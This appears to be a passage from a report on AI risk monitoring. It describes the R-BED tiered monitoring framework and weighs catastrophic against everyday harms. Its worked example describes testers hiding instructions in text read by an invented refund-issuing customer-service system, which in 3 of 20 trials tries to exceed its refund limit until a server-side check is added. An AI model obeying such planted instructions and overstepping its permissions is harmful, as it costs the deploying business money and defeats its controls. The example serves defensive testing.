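In *R-BED*, independent researcher Srivastava (2026) proposes a complete procedure for choosing what to test and monitor based on consequences. He splits expected loss into factors that correspond to *f*, *h* and *s* in the expected-loss formula. He treats misuse separately because the number of attempts changes in response to the system and its safeguards. The results of a misuse test therefore apply only to the version tested and the effort the testers put in.

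R-BED applies to a complete system, including the model, its tools, its permissions and the people who supervise it. Each way the system could cause harm gets a monitoring tier from 1 (closest monitoring) to 4. Severe or irreversible harms are always in tier 1 or 2, even with proven safeguards and fast detection. Minor harms are always in tier 3 or 4, even if they affect many people and the safeguards are weak. By default, tier 2 harms get a daily automatic check and a monthly human review, and tier 3 harms get a weekly check and a quarterly review.

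If a team can't afford all the monitoring, it funds monitoring of the dangers in order of tier, then severity, then the number of people exposed. This is close to severity-first ranking, with exposure used mostly to break ties. A minor harm to ten million people would rank below a severe harm to a few, whatever the expected losses. Srivastava reserves some of the effort for random audits, which could catch dangers that the ranking put too low. He also requires at least one worst-case scenario for every serious danger, because a low expected loss doesn't show that an organisation could survive the event.

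His worked example is an invented customer-service system that can issue refunds. Testers hide instructions in the text it reads, and in 3 of 20 trials the system tries to issue a refund above its limit. The developers then add a separate check on the payment server. In 60 forced attempts, no excessive refund gets through, so the upper end of the 95% interval for the failure rate is 6%. That meets the 10% limit set for a small trial, but it would be far too weak for a dangerous medical action.

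No one has tested whether R-BED works, as Srivastava acknowledges. He lists seven hypotheses for others to test, including that allocating monitoring by his tiers prevents more expected harm than allocating it by frequency or spreading it evenly. His example can't support this hypothesis because he invented the data. Researchers testing it should include cases in which many dangers share the top tier, given what happened with NASA's list of critical items.

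### Catastrophes and everyday harms

Some critics object that focusing on catastrophes diverts effort from harms that AI systems already cause, such as bad advice to people in crisis, false accusations and wrong medical answers. The frameworks partly support this objection, since OpenAI's thresholds start at thousands of deaths and Google DeepMind's definition leaves out harms that happen regularly. If a company stops a release only when a model crosses such a threshold, an everyday harm can grow very large without preventing a release.

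Comparing expected losses can support either side. Suppose a model's bad answers contribute to 500 deaths a year (an invented figure), each in a separate incident. The expected number of deaths would be the same for a disaster that killed 100,000 people and had a one in 200 chance of happening each year, or one that killed 10 million and had a one in 20,000 chance. Nobody can measure either probability, so people who disagree about them can reach opposite conclusions from the same formula.

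The better argument for putting catastrophes first in testing before release is that developers can't safely learn about them afterwards. OpenAI could count conversations about suicide, change its model and count again, but nobody can do that with an engineered pandemic. This argument applies only to the order of work before release, so it isn't a reason to work less on everyday harms after release, when evidence about them is most plentiful. Learning about a harm after release also means that some people are harmed first, so the argument doesn't justify delaying a fix for a common failure that the developer already knows about.

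The two kinds of work also overlap. Angell and colleagues used the same method for dangerous requests as for estimating how often models flatter users or make things up. A test that catches careless changes to software could prevent an ordinary bug or another failure on the scale of CrowdStrike's. The two compete when they need different people, such as weapons experts for one set of tests and psychiatrists for another. In that case, a company can set a separate minimum for each kind of harm, so that neither team has to prove its danger is worse than the other's to get any money.
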